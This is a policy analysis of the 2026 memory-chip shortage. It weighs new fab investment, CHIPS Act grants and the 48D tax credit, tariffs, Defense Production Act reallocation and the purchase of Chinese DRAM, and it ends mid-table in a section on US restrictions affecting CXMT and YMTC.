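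On July 9, 2026, Micron increased its planned US investment to more than $250 billion through 2035. It eventually aims to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). Micron has 20.6% of world DRAM revenue, so at its present share that would be about 8% of the world's DRAM. Dan Kim, chief strategy officer at TechInsights, expects the United States to account for nearly 70% of DRAM demand in 2030 (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"*), so the country would still import most of its memory.

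A fab's location has little effect on memory prices. Memory chips are light and valuable, and makers ship them worldwide, so a new fab in South Korea helps an American carmaker about as much as one of the same size in Idaho. A US fab has other advantages, such as continuing to supply American factories if a war closed Asian ports. The coalition asked for capacity in the United States and allied jurisdictions, which allows for building wherever is quicker.

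### Why a new fab takes about five years

Hutcheson estimates that a fab takes five years from concept to volume production. A company first chooses a site, arranges power and water, and obtains permits. These steps can take months next to an existing fab, or several years on undeveloped land.

Constructing the building and its cleanroom takes roughly two years, and installing hundreds of machines then takes another six to 12 months. The company has to order some of the machines far in advance, including the EUV scanners that print the finest patterns on a wafer.

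Trial production comes next. Hutcheson notes that a chip takes three months to make, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait almost that long to see whether the finished chip works. Several rounds of this can take six months to a year. Finally, customers test the chips, which takes a server maker months and can take a carmaker more than two years.

Companies overlap some of these stages, and Micron can skip the longest by buying an existing fab building. In January 2026 it agreed to buy one in Taiwan from PSMC for $1.8 billion, and it expected significant DRAM output there from the second half of 2027. Few such buildings are for sale, however.

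### When the main projects will open

The table gives the latest dates found for each project. The dates for Idaho, Indiana, Yongin and Pyeongtaek come from company announcements made before the June letter.

| Project | Product | First output |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Yongin, South Korea (first fab) | DRAM wafers | 2027 |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho (first fab) | DRAM wafers | mid-2027 |
| SK Hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM packaging | second half of 2028 |
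| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, South Korea (fifth fab) | DRAM wafers | 2028 |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho (second fab) | DRAM wafers | end of 2028 |
| Micron, Clay, New York (first fab) | DRAM wafers | 2029 |
| Samsung and SK Hynix, southwestern South Korea (four fabs) | memory wafers | probably the 2030s |

Some of these schedules have moved earlier. In September 2025 Micron expected the first Idaho wafers in the second half of 2027, but three months later it moved the date to mid-2027. According to *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산* (박, 2026), Micron poured the first concrete in New York in July 2026, about four years after it announced the project, and DRAM production there should start in 2029. Micron had earlier expected supply from New York to begin in 2030.

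SK Hynix has broken ground on a plant in Indiana that will stack and package DRAM chips made in fabs elsewhere, so it will not add to the world's DRAM supply. The plant could even reduce the supply left for carmakers and router makers if SK Hynix uses more wafers for HBM to keep it busy.

The largest plan is in southwestern South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix intend to spend 800 trillion won (more than $500 billion) on four memory fabs. This is consistent with the CSIS figure for two new facilities per company. The Korean government has promised to provide power and water, and to prepare the industrial sites within five years. A Korean lawmaker said at the seminar where Kim spoke that the number of fabs might grow from four to nine.

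### How much the makers already spend

SEMI projected that worldwide spending on memory equipment for 300-millimeter fabs would rise 29% in 2026 to $52 billion, the first year above $50 billion, and another 11% in 2027 to $57 billion. DRAM equipment accounts for $37 billion of the 2026 total and NAND flash equipment for $14 billion. SEMI expects annual spending to grow 19% a year over the five years to 2029, more than doubling.

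These are large increases, but sales have grown much faster. DRAM makers took in more than $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, two and a half weeks of sales would pay for all the DRAM equipment that SEMI expected them to buy in the whole year. (Buildings are extra.)

To expand faster, memory makers therefore need more cleanrooms for their machines and confidence that customers will still want the chips in 2029, not more money. A subsidy can't speed up construction, but it can influence where a company builds and whether it takes the risk.

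New fabs also need more raw materials. Micron is investing $500 million in GlobalWafers' plant in Sherman, Texas, the only one in the US that makes blank 300-millimeter wafers. *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion* (James, 2026) reports that the investment and a 10-year supply agreement together meet the conditions GlobalWafers' chief executive had set for expanding the plant. SEMI reported that suppliers of specialty chemicals and high-purity gases were also under strain.

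### CHIPS Act grants

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies. The Commerce Department negotiates each company's grant and pays it in installments as the company reaches agreed milestones. Micron, for example, received a payment in 2025 after completing a stage of construction in Idaho.

Micron's grants for its fabs in Idaho, New York and Virginia total up to $6.4 billion. That looked substantial in 2024, when memory makers were recovering from a slump. In June 2026 Micron forecast revenue of about $50 billion for its next quarter, with a gross margin of 86% and operating expenses of less than $2 billion. That implies an operating profit of about $41 billion. At that rate, Micron would earn as much as its grants are worth in about two weeks.

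Even at Micron's unit that sells to carmakers and makers of embedded devices, the operating margin rose from 11% to 75% within a year, so a new grant would hardly change what the company can afford to build. A grant might persuade Samsung or SK Hynix to resume making memory wafers in the United States, but the department had awarded most of the $39 billion by January 2025, and a large new program would need money from Congress.

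Representative Khanna has accused the Commerce Department of undermining existing grants. In the letter of July 22, 2026, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, he cited press reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had not received all the money they were promised. Other reports suggested that the department was delaying grants, or considering whether to cancel them or demand shares in the companies. Khanna asked Lutnick to say by August 15 whether the reports were accurate, and which companies and amounts were involved.

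The demand for shares had a precedent in August 2025, when the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. A Korean company could reasonably wonder whether its own terms would change too. Khanna quoted an industry source who said uncertain incentives made it challenging to build memory fabs in the United States.

But Khanna's suggestion that the department also helped create the conditions for the surge in electronics prices is weak. SK Hynix's $458 million was for the packaging plant in Indiana, and Samsung's $4.74 billion was for plants in Texas that make logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Neither grant would have produced a DRAM wafer in 2026, no matter how promptly the department paid. The Biden administration, which Khanna praised for preparing for the shortage, chose these projects.

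Delayed payments could still affect where Samsung and SK Hynix build fabs over the next decade. If the companies come to distrust American promises, they have a good alternative in South Korea, where the government is preparing land for their fabs.

### The 48D tax credit

The CHIPS Act also created a tax credit, known as 48D after its section of the tax code. It began at 25% of the cost of a chip factory and its equipment. Congress raised it to 35% for property that goes into service after 2025, according to Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. A company that spends $10 billion on qualifying property receives $3.5 billion, even if it owes less than that in tax, because the credit is refundable.

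For a large investor, the tax credit is worth far more than a grant. If $200 billion of Micron's planned spending qualified, the credit would be $70 billion, 11 times the value of its grants.

The credit excludes property whose construction begins after December 31, 2026, according to the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*. Treasury rules generally allow ten years to complete a project that starts on time. Micron's first fabs in Idaho and New York are already under construction, so the deadline threatens projects that would open in the 2030s more than the capacity due before then.

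Congress had not extended the credit by late November. SEMI (2026) and 23 companies, including Samsung and SK Hynix, had urged it to do so in May. In *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association and 17 other groups from sectors including vehicles, wireless communications and medical technology made the same request that month. Several of the coalition's industries therefore have reason to support an extension, although the June letter mentions only the CHIPS Act and similar programs.

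In August, Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee, backed extending the credit. On November 19, Senators John Cornyn (R-Texas) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) introduced a bill to extend it by five years. The bill went to the Finance Committee, according to 박's report of November 27.

Time is short, because a bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January has to start again. According to *美 민주당 의회 장악…삼성·SK하이닉스, 반도체 35% 세액공제 연장 주목* (서, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers by then, which adds another uncertainty. The new Congress could extend the credit retroactively, but a company can't safely plan a $20 billion fab around that possibility.

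Supporters of an extension argue that a short deadline doesn't suit an industry that needs years to find sites and obtain permits. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wrote in November that a long-lasting credit would attract more investment than a higher but short-lived one, and asked Congress to extend it to 2032. During a shortage, though, a deadline can be useful, because a company that expects to lose a credit worth 35% of its costs by waiting until January has a strong reason to start in December. An extension would remove that pressure, so it would help companies plan for the long term but wouldn't get any fab started sooner.

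The credit also has opponents. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, calls it a data center subsidy and wants Congress to let it expire on schedule. Data centers do benefit, since they now buy more than half of all memory and the makers are building new capacity largely for them. But other buyers compete for the same wafers and would also benefit from a larger supply. A stronger objection is that the makers earn enough to build without help, in which case much of the credit pays for fabs they would have built anyway, though perhaps in another country.

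SEMI wants the credit to match or exceed what other leading economies offer. According to SEMI's account in Leddy's article, South Korea and Taiwan have tax credits for research, and Japan reduces corporate tax by 20% and also offers grants. If every country tried to offer more than the others, chipmakers would collect larger subsidies without necessarily building more fabs.

SEMI also suggested temporary tax credits or deductions for people who buy certain electronics. These would help households but would not increase the supply of memory. If the supply of chips is fixed, a $100 credit on a laptop encourages more people to buy one, which pushes the price back up, and much of the money would end up with sellers and chipmakers.

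### Investment pledges from Japan and South Korea

In 2025 Japan pledged to invest $550 billion and South Korea $350 billion in the United States, in return for lower tariffs on their exports. The coalition wanted the administration to use deals like these. Both deals list semiconductors among the industries eligible for investment, but neither reserves an amount for memory.

Only $200 billion of the Korean pledge could go toward memory production, because the other $150 billion is set aside for shipbuilding. South Korea agreed to pay no more than $20 billion of that $200 billion in any year. The four fabs planned in southwestern South Korea will cost an average of at least $125 billion each, so the whole $200 billion would pay for about one and a half fabs of that size. The money is also meant for energy, medicines and other priorities.

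The money could still help if it paid for power lines, water supply or part of a fab that a company already wanted to build, but it can't easily persuade a company that doesn't want to build one. Samsung and SK Hynix have their engineers, suppliers and existing fabs in South Korea, and the South Korean government would rather keep the most advanced production there. Moving a planned fab to the United States could also delay it, which would hurt buyers who need memory soon.

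### Chip tariffs

The administration has also threatened tariffs. At a ceremony for Micron's New York fab in January 2026, Lutnick told memory makers to build in America or pay a 100% tariff. In September he said a broad semiconductor tariff was still coming but would exempt companies that committed to US manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

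Gelsinger defends combining tariffs with tax credits because he thinks a tariff gives companies a reason to build in the United States and a tax credit makes the investment affordable, so neither can replace the other. That may be right over ten years, but in the meantime a tariff on memory would make the coalition's problem worse, because there is so little American memory for buyers to switch to.

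A tariff on imported memory chips could also hurt American factories more than foreign ones. Suppose a router contains $40 of imported memory. If a company assembles the router in Texas, a 25% tariff on loose chips adds $10 to the cost. If the company assembles it in Vietnam, the tariff doesn't apply, because the memory arrives inside a finished product. The government could also tax the chips inside finished goods, but then households would pay more for almost every electronic device.

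The tariff's effect depends on which US plants qualify a company for the exemption. If SK Hynix's packaging plant and Samsung's logic fabs are enough, the tariff would add little to memory prices but give neither company much reason to make DRAM in the United States. A stricter rule requiring memory wafers would put more pressure on them to do so, but buyers would pay more for several years.

The administration's latest large chip project, an expansion of TSMC's factories in Arizona, does not produce memory either. President Trump broke ground on it in early December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors that Nvidia and others design. AI processors need HBM, so the expansion will probably increase memory demand.

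### Permits and workers

The coalition and SEMI both want fewer regulatory barriers, and Micron's New York fab is an example of the delays such barriers can cause. Almost three years after announcing the fab in October 2022, Micron had completed only the initial phases of the environmental study and was still working with state and federal authorities towards preparing the site for construction. The site had wetlands, and workers could clear trees only in the colder months because protected bats roost there in summer.

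Micron announced its first Idaho fab only a month before the New York one and expects wafers from it about two years sooner. The Idaho fab is next to the company's headquarters and research center, where much of the infrastructure already existed. Regulation does not explain the whole difference. Memory prices collapsed in the months after both announcements, which gave Micron less reason to hurry, and in 2025 it chose to build a second fab in Idaho before the first one in New York.

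Faster permits would save less time once construction has begun. John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took about 24 months from the start of construction to production in the United States and about 20 months in South Korea. Congress exempted many CHIPS Act projects from federal environmental review in 2024, so some of the remaining obstacles are state and local. SEMI's request for better coordination between federal and state rules addresses these obstacles, but a president cannot order a state to approve a fab.

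A shortage of skilled construction and fab workers is harder to fix. The new fabs will compete with data centers for electricians and pipefitters, so the AI boom may slow fab construction.

### Why the makers fear building too much

A fab ordered during a boom may open in a slump. Suppose memory makers can supply 100 units and buyers want 120 at today's price. Three makers each add 10 units of capacity, which will bring supply to 130. By the time the new fabs open, AI spending has slowed and buyers want only 115.

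Memory buyers respond weakly to price, so even this modest surplus would be very costly for the makers. If halving the price raises purchases by only about 7%, as in the earlier example of a shortage, the price has to fall by nearly 70% before buyers take all 130 units. The makers would keep their fabs running even at that price, because they have already paid for them and can still cover materials, power and wages. Decisions that made sense for each maker would together have caused the price to collapse.

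Oversupply is a realistic worry because TrendForce expects DRAM prices to fall from early 2028, and several of the largest new fabs are due to open in 2028 and 2029. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that a rally in memory shares had already stalled by July 2026 as investors considered possible oversupply. In November, Castellano (2026) warned in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* that the real danger might come only when the new factories start up. Howell (2026), in the CSIS analysis *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also names future overcapacity as a risk.

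Shareholders add to the makers' caution. In March 2026 Micron said its capital spending would exceed $25 billion that fiscal year, above the $22.4 billion analysts expected, and rise by more than $10 billion the following year. The announcement overshadowed an otherwise strong forecast, according to Bloomberg Government's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026).

Kim of TechInsights thinks AI has changed the old cycle. He expects AI companies' demand for memory to last because they are beginning to make a profit. He may be right, but lasting demand would not rule out a glut. If supply grows by 25% and demand by 15%, prices can collapse even in a year of record sales.

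A tax credit encourages memory makers to take this risk, because it pays 35% of the cost whether or not anyone needs the fab when it opens. On a $10 billion fab, the company risks $6.5 billion of its own money and taxpayers risk the other $3.5 billion. Taxpayers would share the loss in a slump, but would share the profit in a boom only through ordinary taxes or a stake like the government's in Intel.

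Long-term agreements like Micron's put more of the risk on customers, who have to pay even if they don't take the chips. A carmaker that signs such a contract gives Micron a reason to build capacity to make memory for cars, which a general tax credit does not. But the carmaker may have to keep paying high prices long after the shortage ends. The coalition's smaller members would struggle to afford that, and they would gain the most from the glut that the chipmakers fear.

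## Whether government should influence who gets memory chips

Most of the new capacity will arrive in 2028 or later. Until then, a buyer that wants much more memory has to get it largely at the expense of other buyers. The coalition's request that memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market" is therefore more contentious than its other requests. CSIS read it as a call to distribute existing capacity to consumer-facing firms, although new fabs alone could eventually meet the request.

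### What the request could mean

Officials could respond in at least five ways, from the mildest to the most forceful:

| Approach | What officials would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collect data on orders, stocks and deliveries | Commerce Department chip survey, 2021 |
| Persuasion | Ask makers to reserve chips for certain buyers | Appeals to Taiwan for car chips, 2021 |
| Conditions on subsidies | Tie a grant or tax credit to supplying certain buyers | A clause reserving part of a new fab's output for carmakers (hypothetical) |
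| Priority or allocation orders | Order makers to fill some orders first or set output aside | US vaccine supplies, 2020–21 |
| Price controls | Cap the price of memory | US gasoline, 1970s |

The coalition explicitly asked for monitoring in another item on its list, but it did not ask for price controls. Its appeal to NCTA's two addressees to work with chipmakers and chip buyers sounds like a request to use persuasion.

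The letter's vague wording probably helped the nine associations agree. They all think data centers take too many memory chips, but their members compete for the rest. A rule that put cars first could leave fewer chips for routers and laptops, and the broadband and retail associations might not have signed a request for one.

Governments can sometimes persuade chipmakers to make more of a scarce chip. In early 2021, American, German and Japanese officials asked Taiwan to help with the shortage of car chips, and TSMC planned to make about 60% more microcontrollers that year than in 2020. Carmakers were also placing new orders by then, so the officials deserve only part of the credit.

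Conditions on subsidies would have less force. Micron earns the value of its CHIPS Act grants in about two weeks, so it could refuse a new grant if it disliked the terms. The 48D tax credit is worth far more, but Congress would have to write the condition into law, and the condition would apply mainly to fabs that open years from now.

### The case for redirecting chips

A case for the stronger measures needs three premises:

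1. The highest bidder is not always the buyer whose shortage does the most harm.
2. Contracts shut smaller buyers out, even some who would pay the going price.
3. Government can redirect supply without reducing it.

A company's bid depends on how much it stands to gain and how much money it has. If a missing chip stops a car plant, the carmaker counts its own lost profit but not the wages that its suppliers' workers lose. A hospital that waits longer for a scanner doesn't bear most of the harm from a late diagnosis. A household with $150 to spend on a phone can't outbid Microsoft for memory, however badly it needs the phone.

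The premise about bidders is true, but it supports less intervention than it seems to. A carmaker could afford to pay several times the spot price for memory rather than lose a sale, so a market in which it could bid would already favor it over a data center. Poor households are a stronger case for intervention, but a discount on a phone would help them more directly than an order allocating DRAM, and officials would not have to decide how much memory each industry deserves. Data centers also serve hospitals and small businesses, so taking chips from data centers does some harm to people who never bid for memory.

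The premise about contracts is stronger. Long-term agreements allocate chips, because they settle who will get them before anyone else can bid. CSIS points out that multiyear contracts reduce uncertainty for the largest buyers, while smaller companies, universities and even governments face higher prices and less access to computing power.

These agreements also shift risk to buyers who don't have one. Suppose a maker plans to produce 100 units and has promised 75 of them, roughly Micron's position for 2027. If production problems reduce output by 5%, the contract customers still get their 75 units, while the other buyers get 20 instead of 25, a 20% cut.

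The contracts also make a glut less risky for the makers and discourage inflated orders, but a small company can't offer a large deposit or commit to purchases in 2029.

Small buyers could combine their orders. Suppose 200 rural internet providers each buy 5,000 routers a year, with one gigabyte of DDR4 in each. At the spot price of late November, each provider's memory costs about $215,000, which is too small an order to interest Samsung. Together they need about $43 million worth, and a router maker acting for all of them could at least ask for a contract. A government guarantee for the contract deposit would help such a group without taking chips that anyone else has already bought. But it would not increase the supply of chips, so some other buyer without a contract would get less.

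### How much supply government would have to redirect

An order to send chips to a different customer doesn't reduce a fab's output that month. Whether such an order is a good idea depends a lot on how many chips officials want to redirect.

American plants build about 10 million vehicles a year. At 16 gigabytes per vehicle, the plants need 0.16 exabytes of DRAM, or 0.4% of global capacity, which Commercial Times put at 40 exabytes. If the plants were short a tenth of the memory they need and data centers supplied it, the data centers would lose less than 0.1% of their own. Medical devices would probably need even less.

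If the world's phone makers sell 1.2 billion phones with an average of 8 gigabytes, they use nearly 10 exabytes. Restoring a tenth of that would take about 5% of data centers' memory, some 60 times as much as in the car example. Data centers would lose fewer bits if chipmakers took the wafers from HBM. A narrow rule for cars and medical equipment would therefore hardly affect AI companies, but a rule for "all segments" could affect them a good deal.

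Even a small redirection has practical problems. A carmaker that needs LPDDR4 can't use a DDR5 server module, so a government order may have to change what the fab makes as well as where it ships the product. The carmaker would then wait months for the chips.

Redirecting supply can also hurt people officials weren't thinking about. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because government orders for covid vaccines had taken its production slots at the manufacturer Catalent. Supplies resumed the following spring. The vaccines were almost certainly worth the disruption to these patients' treatment.

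Officials also have to decide how much each buyer needs. In 1974, federal rules divided gasoline largely according to past purchases. Drivers were taking fewer long trips by then, so some rural and holiday areas had plenty while drivers in cities queued. If officials divided memory according to 2024 purchases, they would reserve chips for phones that people no longer want. If they instead asked companies how much they needed, every company would have a reason to exaggerate.

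### Senator Moreno's proposal

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had made a more specific request seven weeks before the coalition. In a letter dated April 14, he asked Secretary Lutnick to work with Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix to ensure that the US auto industry was "fully supplied", and to give priority to domestic demand. His office's press release, *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026), has a headline about withholding chips from foreign buyers until that happens, but the letter does not ask for this.

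Moreno cited the car industry's importance to Ohio, where it supports about 329,400 jobs, nearly one in ten. He wrote that manufacturers there were warning that a lack of chips could stop plants as early as May. Ford and GM have reported no such stoppage since. The warning is a poor basis for an emergency order in December, though it may have been honest, and smaller suppliers may have had trouble that never became public.

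His two priorities would also help different buyers. Putting domestic buyers first would favor Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Ford, since many of the largest data centers are in the United States. Only the priority for cars would help carmakers compete with those technology companies for chips.

The export restriction in the headline would be riskier because the United States imports nearly all its memory. It has little to withhold and would suffer badly if other governments copied the policy.

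### SEMI's objection

SEMI replied on July 1. Its main objection, made in a single sentence, was that "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions risk prolonging the demand downturn". SEMI presumably meant the shortage, since demand was surging.

SEMI wrote that intervention risked prolonging the shortage, which can happen without the shortage becoming more severe. Some news reports made this claim stronger. Morales (2026), in *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention*, stated in the headline that intervention would worsen the situation. The Next Web's *The chip industry has a warning for Trump* (2026) reported SEMI as warning that steering prices or capacity would only deepen the shortage. Wang (2026), in *SEMI warns Trump admin against meddling in memory market*, kept the uncertainty by writing that intervention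 "could worsen" the shortage. SiliconANGLE's *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (2026) was closer still to SEMI's position, since its headline limits the objection to broad interventions.

SEMI objected only to measures that distort prices or capacity decisions. Monitoring distorts neither, and an order to supply a few carmakers at the market price would probably have little effect on them. An order to move 5% of data centers' memory to phones would clearly interfere with what memory makers produce. SEMI also accepted that "targeted policies" could speed up domestic supply. It didn't give an example of an intervention that had prolonged a shortage or explain how one would.

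SEMI would rather let the makers manage the shortage through long-term agreements and their own allocations to critical sectors. It therefore agrees with the coalition that some chips should be reserved for important buyers, but they disagree about whether the makers alone should decide who gets them. The makers know far more than officials about which chips they can produce, but they have no particular reason to consider a hospital's patients or a rural provider's customers.

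Besides tax credits for shoppers, SEMI proposed temporary tax relief to keep higher equipment costs from shrinking companies' investment budgets. This would help a firm that struggles to pay for chips, but not one whose supplier has none to sell. The relief could also influence who gets memory, though more gently than a government order would. If Congress gave it to medical device makers but not to cloud companies, the device makers could bid more and would get a larger share of the chips.

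### Whether intervention would discourage new fabs

The most plausible reason to believe SEMI is that high prices encourage memory makers to build more capacity. SEMI has an obvious interest in this argument, which is a reason to check it but not to reject it. Its members include Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to The Next Web. Micron and SK Hynix each passed a market value of $1 trillion in May, according to 杨, and Micron's shares had risen more than 278% in 2026 by the time of the June letter.

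Memory makers are short of cleanrooms rather than money, so their current profits matter less to supply than SEMI's allies might suggest. If prices halved and costs stayed the same, Micron's gross margin would fall from 86% to 72%, and it would still have no reason to cut production.

Expected profits matter more. Suppose a fab earns $10 billion in a boom year and loses $3 billion in each of two slump years, for a total profit of $4 billion. If the makers expect government to cut the profit by 40% in every boom, the remaining $6 billion only covers the slump losses, and the fab isn't worth building. A price cap in 2026 could therefore reduce supply in 2031, even if it didn't reduce current output.

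A price cap would also fail to help many of the people it was meant for. At a lower price, buyers would want more memory than makers could supply, so the makers would have to turn some buyers away. They would probably keep serving their largest customers. A small router maker that can now get chips by paying a trader's price might get none. Samsung could also sell more of its output in countries without a cap.

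Priority orders at the market price are easier to defend, because the maker loses little revenue. The main danger is to long-term agreements, in which customers pay deposits because they expect to receive the chips. If officials often gave those chips to others, customers would pay less for the agreements, and makers would be less certain when deciding whether to build factories. Rare orders for small quantities would do much less damage than an open-ended power to rearrange contracts.

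SEMI's argument is therefore strong against price controls, moderate against large reallocations, and weak against monitoring or a small, temporary priority for equipment that patients depend on. Higher prices may well lead to new fabs by 2029, but a company that runs out of chips in 2027 may go out of business before they open.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The main legal tool for redirecting memory chips is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the President require companies to accept certain orders and fill them before others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

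A priority passes down the supply chain. For example, a contractor making radios for the Army under a priority order must pass the priority on to its circuit board supplier, which must pass it on to its own memory supplier. Some of the federal contractors the coalition worried about may therefore already have a way to get memory ahead of ordinary customers.

The President can also allocate materials more directly, by making a company reserve capacity, telling it whom to supply or limiting how much of a material may go to a particular use. The government allocated steel, copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War. The act also lets the President designate materials as scarce and ban hoarding them. Such a ban could apply to traders who hold memory for resale, although the evidence of hoarding is weak.

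The President can control the distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The President must also find that defense needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". High laptop prices would not meet this test. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so officials could more easily justify an order for phone networks or hospitals.

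A bigger obstacle is that the act gives Washington no direct control over fabs in South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of their memory. Officials could try to redirect chips held by the companies' American subsidiaries, but the companies could respond by sending fewer to the US. The government could more easily use the act at Micron's Virginia fab, which makes older types of DRAM for cars.

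Other parts of the act are less coercive. The government can demand information from companies about their production and supplies. It can also sponsor voluntary agreements, in which competitors coordinate under official supervision and gain a defense against antitrust suits. Memory makers could use such an agreement to set aside a small reserve for medical equipment. Officials would have to watch it closely, because the three largest sellers could use meetings about supply to discuss prices.

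The act doesn't permit price controls unless Congress first authorizes them by joint resolution. Its original power to set prices expired in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

Most of the act is temporary, but its restriction on price controls and the power to sponsor voluntary agreements are permanent. The temporary provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress later extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law then moved the date to December 11, according to its text in the Congressional Record (2026). President Trump signed that law on September 2, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). In early December, the temporary provisions were still in force but had only days left under the stopgap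 law.

A House bill would extend the act to September 2031 and allow the President to issue priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. Since a president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress, the new condition would probably make an order on memory more awkward politically but not prevent one.

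### The 2021 chip survey

The government has monitored chip supply before. In September 2021, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers, distributors and buyers about their stocks, orders, delivery times and production problems. Answering was voluntary, but Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she could compel companies that refused. Several Asian chipmakers worried about revealing customers' secrets, and some left out details about individual customers.

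The department received more than 150 responses and published its findings in January 2022. The median buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five. Median demand was about 17% higher than in 2019, while chip factories were running at over 90% of capacity. The worst shortages were in certain older chips, including the microcontrollers in cars and medical devices. The main bottleneck was the number of wafers that factories could process.

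Officials learned from the survey where the problem was, but it didn't redirect any chips. The department promised to work with companies on the scarcest types and to look into complaints that brokers were charging very high prices. It also used the findings to press Congress for chip subsidies, which became law as part of the CHIPS Act that August. By then demand for phones and computers was falling, and parts of the shortage were easing for reasons that had little to do with the survey.

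A similar survey of memory could be more useful, because the missing information is more specific. TrendForce and others already publish prices and total output, but not how many orders from small buyers the makers have refused, which medical devices are a few weeks from running out of a chip, or how much memory sits in warehouses because a data center is waiting for power. This information would show whether contracts shut out companies that would pay, and whether a small reserve could fix the problem.

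If companies suspect that officials will later divide chips according to their answers to the Commerce Department, they will overstate their needs. Commerce could reduce this problem by asking for records of orders, deliveries and stocks instead of estimates of future need. It would also have to publish totals without revealing any company's contracts.

### How the government has responded

Treasury, Commerce and the White House do not appear to have replied publicly to the June letter. On July 22 Representative Khanna asked Lutnick how the department responded to the trade groups' concerns and what it planned to do about them.

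Lutnick has used persuasion mainly to get more factories built in the United States. According to 杨, he was already pressing Samsung and SK Hynix to build there when the coalition wrote its letter. In July he called on Samsung to expand US memory production, Farooqui (2026) reported in *US government wants Samsung to make more memory chips in the country*. These efforts address the coalition's request for capacity, but not its request about who gets the chips that makers can produce now.

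The administration has used the DPA for other goods. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $50 million for power transmission, both from a $1 billion fund. Officials justified several projects partly as a way to lower energy costs, so they might accept a similar argument about the cost of electronics. But these payments were for expanding supply, which is much less controversial than telling a company which customers to serve. The whole fund would pay for only a small part of a memory fab.

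Commerce has already introduced one rule about who gets scarce chips, but it covers AI processors, not memory. Since January, companies exporting certain advanced AI chips have had to certify that there is enough supply for American customers. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of Khanna's committee, welcomed the rule but worried that large Chinese orders would divert HBM from American companies. The rule protects American buyers of AI processors, who are the coalition's main competitors for memory.

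Antitrust law would help only if the makers had done something illegal, as they have before. In the 2000s the Justice Department collected more than $700 million in fines from Samsung, Hynix and other companies for fixing DRAM prices, while Micron avoided a fine by cooperating. But the three makers can each legally limit production because they remember the last glut, as long as they don't agree to do it together. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by DRAM buyers because similar behavior by the three makers wasn't enough to suggest a conspiracy. Even a successful case would probably take years, and fines would not increase the supply of memory.

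## Whether US companies should buy Chinese memory chips

Some buyers hope to get memory sooner from China. The coalition's request about "alternative sourcing" did not mention Chinese chips. Within weeks, though, the debate turned to Chinese chips because Apple asked the administration about buying from CXMT and members of both parties objected.

### What CXMT and YMTC make

CXMT makes DRAM, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes mostly NAND flash. CXMT has 9% of DRAM revenue, less than half of Micron's share. YMTC is closer to its rivals, with 13% of the NAND flash market in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Jefferies figure in Inshorts' *Chinese chip firms gain share as AI memory demand rises*. Micron had about 15% the next quarter.

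CXMT's factories are larger than its revenue suggests. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports a Citrini Research forecast that CXMT will be able to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, only 25,000 fewer than Micron. But CXMT earns less from each wafer, partly because its older processes fit fewer bits on each. Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026) puts it "two to three generations" behind the leaders. CXMT also lacks the big three's income from HBM. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November.

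The gap is smaller in ordinary memory. CXMT's densest DDR5 chips hold 24 gigabits, while the leaders' hold 32, according to SemiWiki. TrendForce's *CXMT* describes the company as the largest supplier of LPDDR4X, an older type of memory common in cheaper phones, thanks to Chinese subsidies and production cuts by the Korean and American makers. MERICS's *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot* warns that European carmakers and industrial companies could come to depend on China for such chips.

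YMTC is also moving into DRAM. It plans to use half of a new plant to make the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*.

### What US law forbids

News reports often call both companies "blacklisted", but no US law stops an American company from buying their standard chips for ordinary commercial products. The rules that apply to them restrict other things:

| Rule | What it restricts | CXMT | YMTC |
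|---|---|---|---|
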